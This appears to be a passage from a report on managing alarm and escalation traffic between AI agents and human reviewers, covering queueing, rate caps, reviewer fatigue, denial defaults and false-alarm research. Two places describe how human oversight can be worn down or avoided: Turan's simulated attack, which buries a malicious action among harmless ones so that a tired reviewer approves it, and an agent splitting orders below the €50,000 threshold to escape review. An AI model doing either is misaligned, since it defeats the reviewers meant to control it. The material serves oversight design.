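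Some classification errors do more harm than others. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) analyses a busy queue that serves short jobs before long ones. Sending some long jobs to the front does limited harm, but if the system sends too many short jobs to the back, the queue may lose all the benefit of sorting and grow as fast as it would under first come, first served. According to *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), when it is unclear which of two classes does more harm if delayed, wrongly serving the small class first is much worse than wrongly serving the large one first, because every job in the large class then waits longer. A reviewer who has 200 alarms of one kind and 5 of another, and doesn't know which kind is more urgent, should lean towards the 200.

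Senders may also overstate urgency on purpose, or because their developers told them to be careful. If 90% of the alarms in the example with 11 alarms an hour carry the urgent label, those alarms wait about 26 minutes and the other 10% wait more than five hours. Honest senders would then wait less if they used the label too. Once all of them do, everyone waits 55 minutes again and the label no longer distinguishes urgent alarms from the rest.

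One solution is to charge for priority. *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue* (Haviv and Ravner, 2015) models customers whose priority grows as they wait and who pay for it to grow faster. Some customers buy more when others buy a lot, but a suitable pricing scheme still leads customers to sort themselves into an order like that of the cμ rule. For AI agents, an allowance could replace money. Allowing each agent, say, two urgent alarms a month would give it a reason to save them, but an agent that had used both would have to send its next real emergency as an ordinary alarm. Receivers could avoid that by deducting an alarm from the allowance only when a reviewer finds that it wasn't urgent.

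### Holding alarms back

Many systems implement a rate limit with a token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens. A new token arrives at regular intervals unless the bucket is full, and each alarm uses one. If the bucket is empty, the limiter either drops the alarm or holds it until the next token arrives.

Suppose a bucket holds 5 tokens and gains one every 10 minutes. When 20 alarms arrive at once, the first 5 go through immediately, the sixth after 10 minutes, the seventh after 20, and the last after 150. Without the bucket, a free reviewer who needs 5 minutes for each alarm would reach the last one after 95 minutes. With it, the reviewer catches up after about 45 minutes and then sits idle for 5 minutes in every 10 while the remaining alarms wait. The limit makes sense only if the reviewer has other senders to handle, since it keeps this sender from using more than half the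 reviewer's time in the long run.

A limiter that holds alarms should release the most urgent first, because if it releases them in order of arrival, the only real alarm could wait behind nineteen false ones. A limiter that drops alarms should tell the sender, which could then try another route. Telephone networks use a similar method, call gapping, which lets one call through and then blocks others for a set time. The network can play an announcement to blocked callers so that they don't think help is on the way.

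Deduplication reduces the number of alarms before they reach the bucket. The system gives each alarm a key, such as the name of the fault and its location, and opens an incident for the first alarm with that key. Later alarms with the same key add to the incident's count instead of using a token. If all 20 alarms come from one broken database, the reviewer gets one message at once and the bucket still has 4 tokens. A key that contains only the building is too broad, because a second fire on another floor would look like a repeat of the first. The reviewer should also be able to see the count, because a fault that has spread from 3 machines to 300 needs a different response.

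Waymo's remedy for the San Francisco backlog works in a similar way. The company gave its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Hundreds of cars had each been sending requests to confirm that the light ahead was out of order, and one answer could have resolved most of those requests.

Delay timers and hysteresis prevent repeated alarms when a reading keeps crossing the threshold. A delay timer sends the alarm only if the condition lasts for a set time, such as 60 seconds. Hysteresis uses one threshold to start an alarm and a lower one to end it. If a tank's temperature wavers between 89 and 91 degrees, an alarm that starts at 90 and ends below 90 could go off dozens of times an hour, but one that ends only below 85 goes off once. Hysteresis also works for a monitor that scores a conversation after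 every message. It adds no delay to the first alarm, whereas a timer delays the alarm for every real emergency by its full length and misses any emergency that ends sooner. A timer therefore suits a slowly filling tank but not a gunshot detector.

A separate lane for severe alarms, such as a dedicated phone line and someone to answer it, is expensive if the lane is usually empty. For example, two reviewers might each be able to handle 12 alarms an hour and together receive 12 an hour, a tenth of them severe. If one reviewer handles only severe alarms, queueing formulas give an average wait of about half a minute for those alarms and about 45 minutes for the rest. If both reviewers handle all alarms but take severe ones first, severe alarms wait just under a minute and the rest under two. The separate lane therefore shortens the calculated wait for severe alarms by about 20 seconds but lengthens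 it for the others by about 43 minutes.

The argument for a lane is that a receiver can put an urgent alarm first only if it knows the alarm is there. During the San Francisco blackout, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. A priority rule could not have helped, because nobody had yet heard what the call was about. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the hotline's slow answers as well. The company has since introduced a form of triage and trained more of its hotline dispatchers.

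### Why a cap on each sender is not enough

Even a strict limit of one page a day per AI agent can create a lot of work for reviewers. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each sends its one page, at 5 minutes per page they create 5,000 minutes of work a day, or about 83 hours. Reviewing them all would take eleven people working eight-hour days without a break. If the allowance renews at midnight, many of the pages may arrive just after it.

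*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) builds this into a simulation of software teams. The number of escalations grows in proportion to the work the agents complete, and faster as the code accumulates shortcuts and flaws. Escalations that the developers cannot resolve in one work cycle carry over to the next. If 50 escalations arrive per cycle and the team can resolve 45, the backlog grows by 5 each cycle and reaches 50 after ten cycles. Adding agents increases the number of escalations but not the hours that people have to answer them.

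Even accurate flagging can produce many false alarms when nearly all actions are harmless. At 100,000 actions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.5% produces 500 false alarms, or almost 42 hours of review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends focusing review on cases where it could change the outcome, but doesn't measure whether this saves reviewers any attention.

The receiver therefore needs a cap on the total from all senders, which it can set from its own capacity. One person who works eight hours at 5 minutes per alarm can handle 96, and a cap of 72 keeps utilisation at 75%. A total cap alone would let one faulty agent use up everyone's allowance before breakfast, so the receiver needs both kinds. It also needs a rule for severe alarms that arrive after the cap is reached. Letting them through at the price of a longer queue is usually better than dropping them, provided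 that senders can't label everything as severe. (Control rooms in industry have their own recommended limits on alarms per operator.)

The right cap may be lower than the queue formulas suggest, because the formulas assume that people review the last alarm of the day as well as the first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which treats escalation as a congestion problem, states this assumption and suggests that future models include fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. A guard program scored 125 actions by AI coding agents and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of all actions let 42% of the dangerous ones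 through, the lowest share for any threshold.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attacker had no chance until the number of harmless actions reached about 100. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. The simulation shows that a cap can make oversight safer if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but only a study of real reviewers could establish whether they do.

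### Passing the alarm to a second person

If the first person doesn't answer a page, many systems page someone else after a set time. If each person answers 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three leaves one page in 1,000 unanswered. But each step adds delay, so with 5 minutes per step the third person hears of the problem after 10 minutes. Independence is also doubtful, because a network failure that stops the first phone from ringing may well stop the others.

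This kind of chain is meant to cover for an absent reviewer, and it works badly when the reviewer is only busy. Suppose the system passes on any alarm that has waited 15 minutes. If one reviewer handles 12 alarms an hour, about 11% wait that long when 6 arrive each hour, but about 71% do when 11 arrive. At the higher rate, the second person becomes a regular reviewer, though nobody planned it. If the first person has already started reading an alarm when the second receives it, two people do the same work when the team has the least time to spare. A system can avoid this by letting reviewers mark an alarm as taken, and by passing on the most urgent alarms instead of the oldest.

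### When nobody answers in time

The end of the escalation chain needs a default for when nobody answers in time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes an architecture for AI agents that bases this timeout on how long the action stays reversible. Every rule that refers an action to a person must state a reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone without growing costs. The designer estimates the wait with the M/M/c formula. If the wait is longer than the window, the designer must add staff, change the rule or block the action outright. If nobody can answer within the window, the system denies the action, because Besanson argues that letting it proceed would switch off oversight whenever reviewers are busy.

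In his main example, an agent that places orders for a company must pause at any order of €50,000 or more. Two procurement managers review these orders, taking 6 minutes on average, and the window is 10 minutes. Outside office hours, the order goes to someone on call, and if that person is unavailable, the system denies it. Orders from new suppliers go to a single reviewer who needs half an hour on average, so their window is four hours.

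However, comparing the average wait with the window is too lenient a test. The two managers can handle 20 orders an hour. At 12 an hour, the average wait is only 3.4 minutes, yet 12% of orders wait longer than the ten-minute window and the system denies them. Review time adds to the denials if the clock runs until a decision arrives, as Besanson's description implies. SARC assumes exponentially distributed review times, and with a mean of 6 minutes, 19% of reviews last more than ten minutes, so the system would deny those orders even with no queue. A designer should therefore set a target for the share of requests answered in time.

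Besanson tested the design in a simulation with 1,000 invented orders per run, over 50 runs. A system that checked orders only afterwards let through about 27 orders that should have had approval. SARC let none through when its checks never failed, but 3.7 per run when the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time. SARC also sent about 160 cases per run to people, which is 16 hours of work at 6 minutes per case.

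The design limits the rate of the agent's actions as well as its questions. When spending in a 24-hour period nears a cap, the agent has to slow down. In the simulation, spending exceeded the cap 89.5% less often than in a system without this rule. Besanson attributes the improvement to the rule itself and expects that other designs would benefit equally from one.

He also argues that agents should plan with the rules in mind so that they ask less often, and that under heavy load this can help more than hiring. The formula gives this some support. With 18 requests an hour for the two managers, the average wait is about 26 minutes. Halving the requests reduces the wait to 1.5 minutes, and adding a third manager reduces it to 1.8. But an agent can also ask less often by splitting one large order into several that fall below €50,000, so a drop in requests is an improvement only if the agent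 isn't avoiding review.

### When denial does the damage

Denial is a safe default for a purchase order because not buying something for a day rarely hurts anyone. The reversibility window doesn't measure how long the company can do without the purchase, which is what matters while an order is on hold and there is nothing to undo. The two times can differ greatly. For example, a driver can reverse a decision to stop at a junction within a second, but a stationary car can start to cause harm within minutes.

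Self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when they are unsure, according to Koopman. This is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but during the San Francisco blackout it left cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes across the city. The SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waiting for permission became more harmful as the queue for permission grew.

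Choosing a default requires the same kind of comparison as setting the threshold for an alarm. Suppose an AI system wants to close a valve because it suspects a gas leak, and nobody answers. Closing the valve needlessly does 10 units of harm, and leaving it open during a leak does 1,000. The system should close it if the probability of a leak is above about 1%. If closing it needlessly would cut off a hospital's oxygen and also do 1,000 units of harm, the probability would have to be above 50%. A single default for all of an agent's actions can't be right in both cases.

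Denial is especially dangerous when the action is a call for help. If an agent needs approval to call an ambulance and its reviewer is asleep, it will not call under SARC's default. The emergency is missed, even though the system's log would show that every rule worked as intended. Denial is also especially dangerous for actions that stop or undo something. An agent that notices it is deleting the wrong files should not need permission to stop.

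A system often has a third option besides going ahead or doing nothing. When the outage persisted, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park. This is a better default than stopping in a traffic lane, but it works only if a car can still drive to a suitable place without help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for mandatory backup staff for catastrophic failures, and Koopman says that regulators should require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo's solution was to let the cars decide more for themselves. More than 7,000 crossings are reasonable evidence that they can do so at dark traffic lights, but an earthquake would raise questions that nobody has answered in advance, probably all at once.

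## How senders and reviewers react to heavy alarm traffic

The queueing formulas take the number of alarms as given, but in practice senders respond to the downsides of raising an alarm and the risks of staying silent, and reviewers get tired.

### Why too many alarms join the queue

A sender who adds an alarm to a busy queue has little reason to care about the delay to alarms that arrive later. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, worked out what happens when everyone behaves this way. The model is an M/M/1 queue in which each newcomer sees how many customers are already there and can leave instead of joining. Service is worth R to every customer, each hour until it ends costs C, and leaving costs nothing. If i customers are already there and the server handles μ an hour, a self-interested newcomer joins if

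R ≥ (i + 1)C/μ.

Suppose a review takes 5 minutes on average and is worth 50 units to the sender, who loses 1 unit for each minute until it ends. Senders then join unless ten alarms are already waiting or under review. If 12 alarms arrive an hour, the most the reviewer can handle, the best limit for the senders as a group is four. Naor's formulas give a total net gain of 360 units an hour with that limit and 245 with a limit of ten. The lower limit turns away 20% of alarms instead of 9%, but it cuts the average time until a review ends from 27.5 minutes to 12.5.

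The senders' own limit stays at ten at any level of traffic, while the best limit falls from five at 6 alarms an hour to two at 24 an hour. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* finds the same conflict between private and common interest for other distributions of the time between arrivals.

The receiver can enforce a limit of four by refusing the fifth alarm or by charging for every alarm. At a charge of 28, a sender with three alarms ahead gains 2 by joining the queue, but a sender with four ahead would lose 3. A receiver that kept the money would prefer to charge 40, which lowers the limit to two alarms and reduces the total gain to 340. *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Hilderbrand and Edelson, 1975) shows that when senders differ in how much waiting costs them, the charge that brings in the most money can be too high, too low or exactly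 right.

Refusing and charging have the same effect in Naor's model only because every alarm is worth the same. If values differ, a cap turns away the fifth alarm even when it reports a fire. A fixed charge of 28 lets the fire report through, but it also deters a sender whose alarm is worth 30 from contacting an idle reviewer. The charge should therefore fall when the queue is short. Another option is to charge for priority, as in Haviv and Ravner's model. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices for different classes of user that maximise the total value of the system. Naor's assumption that leaving does no harm is harder to correct, since a sender who has noticed a real emergency and gives up may leave someone in danger.

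### Charges and budgets for AI agents

An operator can include a penalty for using human attention in what an AI agent tries to minimise. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) calculates such a penalty for agents that share one person. Each agent is missing one piece of information for its task. In each period it can search records for that information or do other work, and it can also ask the person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period.

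The charge is the extra loss that two tasks incur because they share a person instead of having one each. Suppose two agents can only wait for answers, and the person is available half the time. The agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. If one task loses 4 per period of delay and the other loses 1, the task that loses 1 should wait, and the charge is 2.

In simulations, a system that used these charges had lower costs than one that ignored congestion, by 2.3% with 4 tasks and 12.1% with 48. Without the charges, agents asked too often and searched too little. Wang and colleagues also had a language model carry out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. The charges saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but little or nothing when the person was always available. The 11.2% is a rough figure from ten sets of tasks, though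 the mathematical model predicted a similar 9.4%.

A simple quota on questions would sometimes be a mistake. An agent with other work to do loses little by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In one example from the paper, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking early is still the best policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time. It also helps if agents can keep searching after they ask and withdraw a question they have answered themselves.

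These charges require one controller that runs every agent and knows how likely each search is to succeed. A police tip line doesn't control the strangers who write to it, and some of them may send heavy traffic on purpose. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a scheme for institutions that anyone can write to, such as patent offices and courts. Each sender with a verified identity gets an allowance of submissions, and each submission beyond it adds to the sender's waiting time. Naito rejects fees because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other senders, whereas people differ far less in how much time they have. Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue*, also propose ways to regulate Naor's queue without payments.

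The scheme also limits reviewers' hours, which protects them from overload but doesn't stop a backlog from growing. Adding staff may only delay the overload. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Nobody has tested the scheme, and senders may adapt to it. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An agent that pays per alarm might similarly pack several problems into one message. That helps if the problems have the same cause, but otherwise it just makes the message longer to read.

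### When silence is punished

Many laws give senders the opposite incentive, because they punish missed reports but not needless ones. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effect on banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering. In the model, a bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal about a transaction. It then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost. The authority sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

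In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and a signal is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 180 transactions as suspicious, and half of those are laundering. Of the 820 that look innocent, 10 (1.2%) are laundering. The authority investigates in proportion to the probability of laundering, so suppose it discovers the truth about 82% of the reported transactions and 2% of the rest.

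For each transaction that looks innocent, the bank compares the cost of a report with the expected fine for not reporting, which is 1.2% × 2% × the fine. If a report costs 50, the bank will report even these transactions once the fine exceeds 205,000. If monitoring costs 9 per transaction, a fine below 10,000 is too low to make the bank monitor.

Between those two amounts, the bank reports only what looks suspicious, and the authority prosecutes 74 of the 100 laundering transactions. If the fine is above 205,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. A report then carries no information, so the authority has to spread the same average effort evenly and prosecutes only about 16 of the 100. It would prosecute as many with no fine and no reports, so a fine this high is worse than none because the bank also has to pay for monitoring and paperwork.

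More harmful laundering makes the problem worse because the authority then investigates more transactions, including ones the bank did not report. This raises the bank's risk from not reporting even if the fine stays the same. In the example, raising the 2% to 4% would halve the highest safe fine to 102,500. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the harm from laundering rises, whereas US lawmakers raised them after the September 2001 attacks.

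Takáts proposes lower fines, a guaranteed period without fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank pay for diluting the value of other reports, much as Naor's toll makes customers pay for delaying others. Banks would then be paying to help the police. Takáts replies to this objection that the authority could return the money to the industry as a whole, though some banks would still gain at the expense of others. More seriously, the model assumes that banks are honest informants and earn nothing from the transactions they handle. A bank that profits from a launderer's business has a reason to stay silent, and lower fines or a fee would strengthen that reason.

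The model also assumes that a report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. An AI monitor can attach a probability to each alarm, so the receiver could sort the alarms even if the monitor sent all of them. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated and senders have no reason to inflate them. The receiver would also still have to handle the volume, which is a problem for child-protection tip lines too.

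### What happened to bank reports

US figures fit the theory but don't establish it. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN, the agency that receives them, warned in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not a transaction was suspicious. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN didn't levy its first fines for failing to report until 2002, after the decline had begun. Other fines had already risen, but prosecutors may also have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

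Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, not only more low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which stronger pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, and suggests that these banks had not reached that point.

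Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, after new rules had left more to banks' own judgement. They concluded that needless reports had probably increased, but that banks had missed fewer cases of laundering. They inferred the second result from a model, because nobody can directly count unreported laundering. They also consider that a report may deter launderers even if it never leads to a trial, an effect that Takáts's prosecution figures leave out.

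### Reviewers who tire

Even honest and well-calibrated senders can make reviews worse by sending too many alarms. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents FALCON, a system that accounts for how many cases a person has already reviewed. The paper assumes that a reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off. In one of its examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after 5 reviews, falls to about 85% after 38, and ends near 70%.

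FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send to a human reviewer, with a limit on how many it can send. Because each review makes later ones less reliable, it may handle a hard case itself late in a session, even though it would have sent the same case to the reviewer earlier. On four image datasets, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, averaged over different ways of dividing the work. On one dataset, when it was trained for each pattern of fatigue, its advantage was 0.8 points with reviewers who barely tired and 5 points with reviewers who tired quickly.

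The reviewers in these tests were simulated. One test took its fatigue curve from radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly calling patients back fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. But the simulation applied that curve to images of colon tissue. It also treated every case as equally tiring and allowed no recovery during a session, so it cannot show whether a break or a fresh colleague would be better than leaving the case to the AI.

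In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 reviews, sending 64% of the coding agents' actions for review let the fewest dangerous ones through. The best share was also 64% when the reviewer began to tire after 10 reviews, and 72% when fatigue began after 50. These percentages are a poor guide for a real system because Turan chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary use, most actions are harmless, so sending 64% of them to a person would mean a great many needless reviews.

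The labels were also one person's judgement. Turan used a language model instead of human reviewers, having it label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The three roles agreed only moderately, and their majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

Turan's result depends on how reliability declines, not on how reliable the reviewer is at first. If the reviewer always caught 60% of dangerous actions, sending every action for review would let 40% through, and sending fewer could only let more through. With Turan's assumed decline, one needless review at the start can lower reliability by 2 percentage points in each of 40 later reviews, which together could catch 0.8 fewer dangerous actions on average. If reliability instead fell as slowly as the radiologists' did, by 0.12 percentage points per reading, even 100 later reviews would together catch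 only 0.12 fewer. The best share of actions to send would then probably be much closer to 100%. People who approve an agent's actions may tire faster than radiologists, but finding out would take experiments on real reviewers.

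## Experiments on people who receive false alarms

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react to false alarms, mostly with students who watch a gauge or a control panel while doing another task. They mainly study the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have received many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it.

Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, first studied fear. He warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then announced a similar one to see how the cancellation changed their reaction. In later experiments, volunteers received three warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, so the later warnings prompted few others to act.

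Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. They had 138 students work on a demanding coordination task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of them or none. In a dissertation on the same students, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed these rates only modestly.

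Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 25% of them, three quarters of the real problems get no response. The person also makes the right decision only 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a missed problem is much worse than a wasted response, the person should answer every alarm under the threshold formula. However bad each kind of error is, matching never does better than the better of two simpler strategies, answering every alarm or ignoring every alarm.

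### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system also affects people while it is silent. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds, and "reliance" to mean taking no action while it is silent. The caretaker who finished dinner before checking an alarm showed low compliance, but had shown reliance by sitting down to dinner instead of patrolling the corridors for smoke. In the simplest theory, false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance, since a detector that often gives false alarms may still never miss a fire.

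*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested this theory with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. Two more groups had alerts that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alerts gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other had 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

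False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students who received false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to respond to a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for students whose aid missed failures and 0.8 for those with no aid. The false-alarm group was also worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings. They had good reason to double-check each alert, but their aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge when no alert sounded. Yet even before an alert, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway. Misses seemed to lower only reliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

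*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), an analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expressed these differences in standard deviations. On two measures, students with the false alarms did 2.2 and 2.4 standard deviations worse than students with no aid. A difference of 0.8 counts as large. Students with the misses did 1.0 worse on one measure and 0.4 better on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Groups of eight are too small to estimate the size of such effects precisely, but the harm from false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance.

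Both aids made 32 errors, but the one prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the one prone to misses sounded 8 times, so some of the harm may have come from the interruptions rather than from distrust. Dixon and colleagues offer this as one of three possible explanations. Another is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is bad. The students could also see the gauge and catch what the aid missed. When a monitor scans millions of conversations that nobody else reads, nobody will catch its misses, so the experiment is not a reason to prefer misses in general.

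Other studies disagree about whether false alarms also lower reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler also found effects of false alarms beyond compliance (*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*). But in a later experiment with a simulated chemical plant, described below, people kept relying on silence even when most alarms were false.

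### How reliable an aid has to be

If an aid makes enough errors, people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon estimated that error level in a 2007 review, which Rein and colleagues describe. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to help at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

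Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of scores and stricter criteria for choosing studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only 2 of their 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and those two came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the line would never have reached zero. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide to one family of simulated flying tasks and only weak support for a general rule.

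It is even less useful when the danger is rare, because reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm. The detector in the earlier example, which screened 10 million conversations, judged 99.9% of them correctly, though only 1% of its flags were real. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, would avoid this problem, but across their studies they found no statistically reliable link between an aid's precision and how much it helped.

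### Why controllers kept responding

The cry-wolf effect does not always appear at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

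The five facilities differ in more than their false alerts, so the comparison could have hidden a small effect. But a plausible explanation for the result is that controllers watch the radar themselves and can judge an alert at a glance. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 students to test how much the chance to check an alarm matters.

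The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system flagged faulty containers of the finished product. In all five groups, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Students earned two points towards a cash bonus for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

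In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all. Individual students responded very differently, although the averages resemble the matching that Bliss and colleagues found. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and 3 answered almost all. Plant managers who tracked only the average response rate would not notice that some operators had stopped responding. Given the bonus, however, ignoring mostly false alarms was the right decision. These students also relied on silence almost completely, regardless of how many of their alarms were false, which supports the simple theory of compliance and reliance.

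In the second experiment, 80 other students could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about 8 seconds, during which they couldn't place orders. With this option, students rarely ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, they checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. This group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. The group whose alarms were 90% true did so on only 87%, because they often acted without checking. But checking took time, and students whose alarms were true half the time or less placed about 61 orders per block of trials, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

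In a third experiment, lengthening the check to 14 seconds made only a small difference. In the fourth, a third task made the students busier, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. Students ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and acted on most without checking when 70% were true. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. People therefore need spare time as well as a way to check. Frequent alarms use up that time, so low precision probably does the most harm to a team already close to capacity.

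Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. When precision was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on alarms without checking them about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. Only three of the studies measured checking, so the second figure is less certain.

The controllers' alerts may also have been too accurate to produce a cry-wolf effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and clearly more slowly when 25% were. At the five facilities, 53% of alerts were true. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers might start to disregard alerts if false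 ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

It is also hard to tell from records alone whether an unanswered alert was harmless. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts during the en-route part of flights were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method is reasonable for measuring distraction, but it can't reveal a cry-wolf effect, since an alert that a controller wrongly ignored might count as a nuisance.

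People who receive public warnings usually have no instrument, such as a radar screen, for checking them. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a high share of a hazard's warnings are false alarms, the warnings become less effective over time at prompting early action. Manzey and colleagues recommend a fixed rule of responding to every alarm when operators can't check it and missing a real one would be disastrous. Airlines usually require pilots to follow such a rule when the cockpit's collision-avoidance system sounds.

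### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A graded alarm shows how likely the danger is, not only that a score has passed a threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are true. A person who answers 20 at random will answer four true alarms on average. Suppose instead that the system marks 20 alarms as "likely", of which 15 are true, and 80 as "possible", of which 5 are true. If the person answers about 75% of the "likely" alarms and 6% of the "possible" ones, matching the share that are true in each group, they still answer about 20 alarms, but about 12 of those are true. The drawback is that the five true alarms marked "possible" are almost never answered.

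In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms, which show how likely a signal is. Participants tracked a target while also judging whether four numbers on a display indicated a signal, and a simulated monitor gave them graded alarms for the second task. The alarms could improve performance on both tasks and did not necessarily take up more attention.

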